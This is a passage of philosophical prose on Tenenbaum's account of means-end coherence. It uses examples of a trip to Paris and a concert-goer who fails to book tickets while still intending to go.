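Tenenbaum then extends the argument to means-end coherence. If he may drop the trip to Paris for no reason, it is hard to see why he must buy a ticket, since he will miss Paris whether he drops the trip or fails to buy the ticket. At most, he must either buy the ticket or give up the trip. Once he can no longer buy one, he should give up the trip, because an intention he cannot carry out will only get in his way.

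On this view, the concert-goer's first mistake was to decide against her own judgement. Whether failing to book was a second mistake seems to depend on what else she was doing. If she had started to arrange her evening around the concert, for example by phoning a babysitter, she was already pursuing it, and Tenenbaum accepts that people must take the steps they judge necessary for what they are already trying to do. If she had done nothing about it, he would have to find the fault in her judgements, but they did not require her to book, because she never judged that she had conclusive reason to go. This difference is odd, because she seems incoherent as soon as she lets the last tickets go while still intending to be there, whether or not she has phoned a babysitter.
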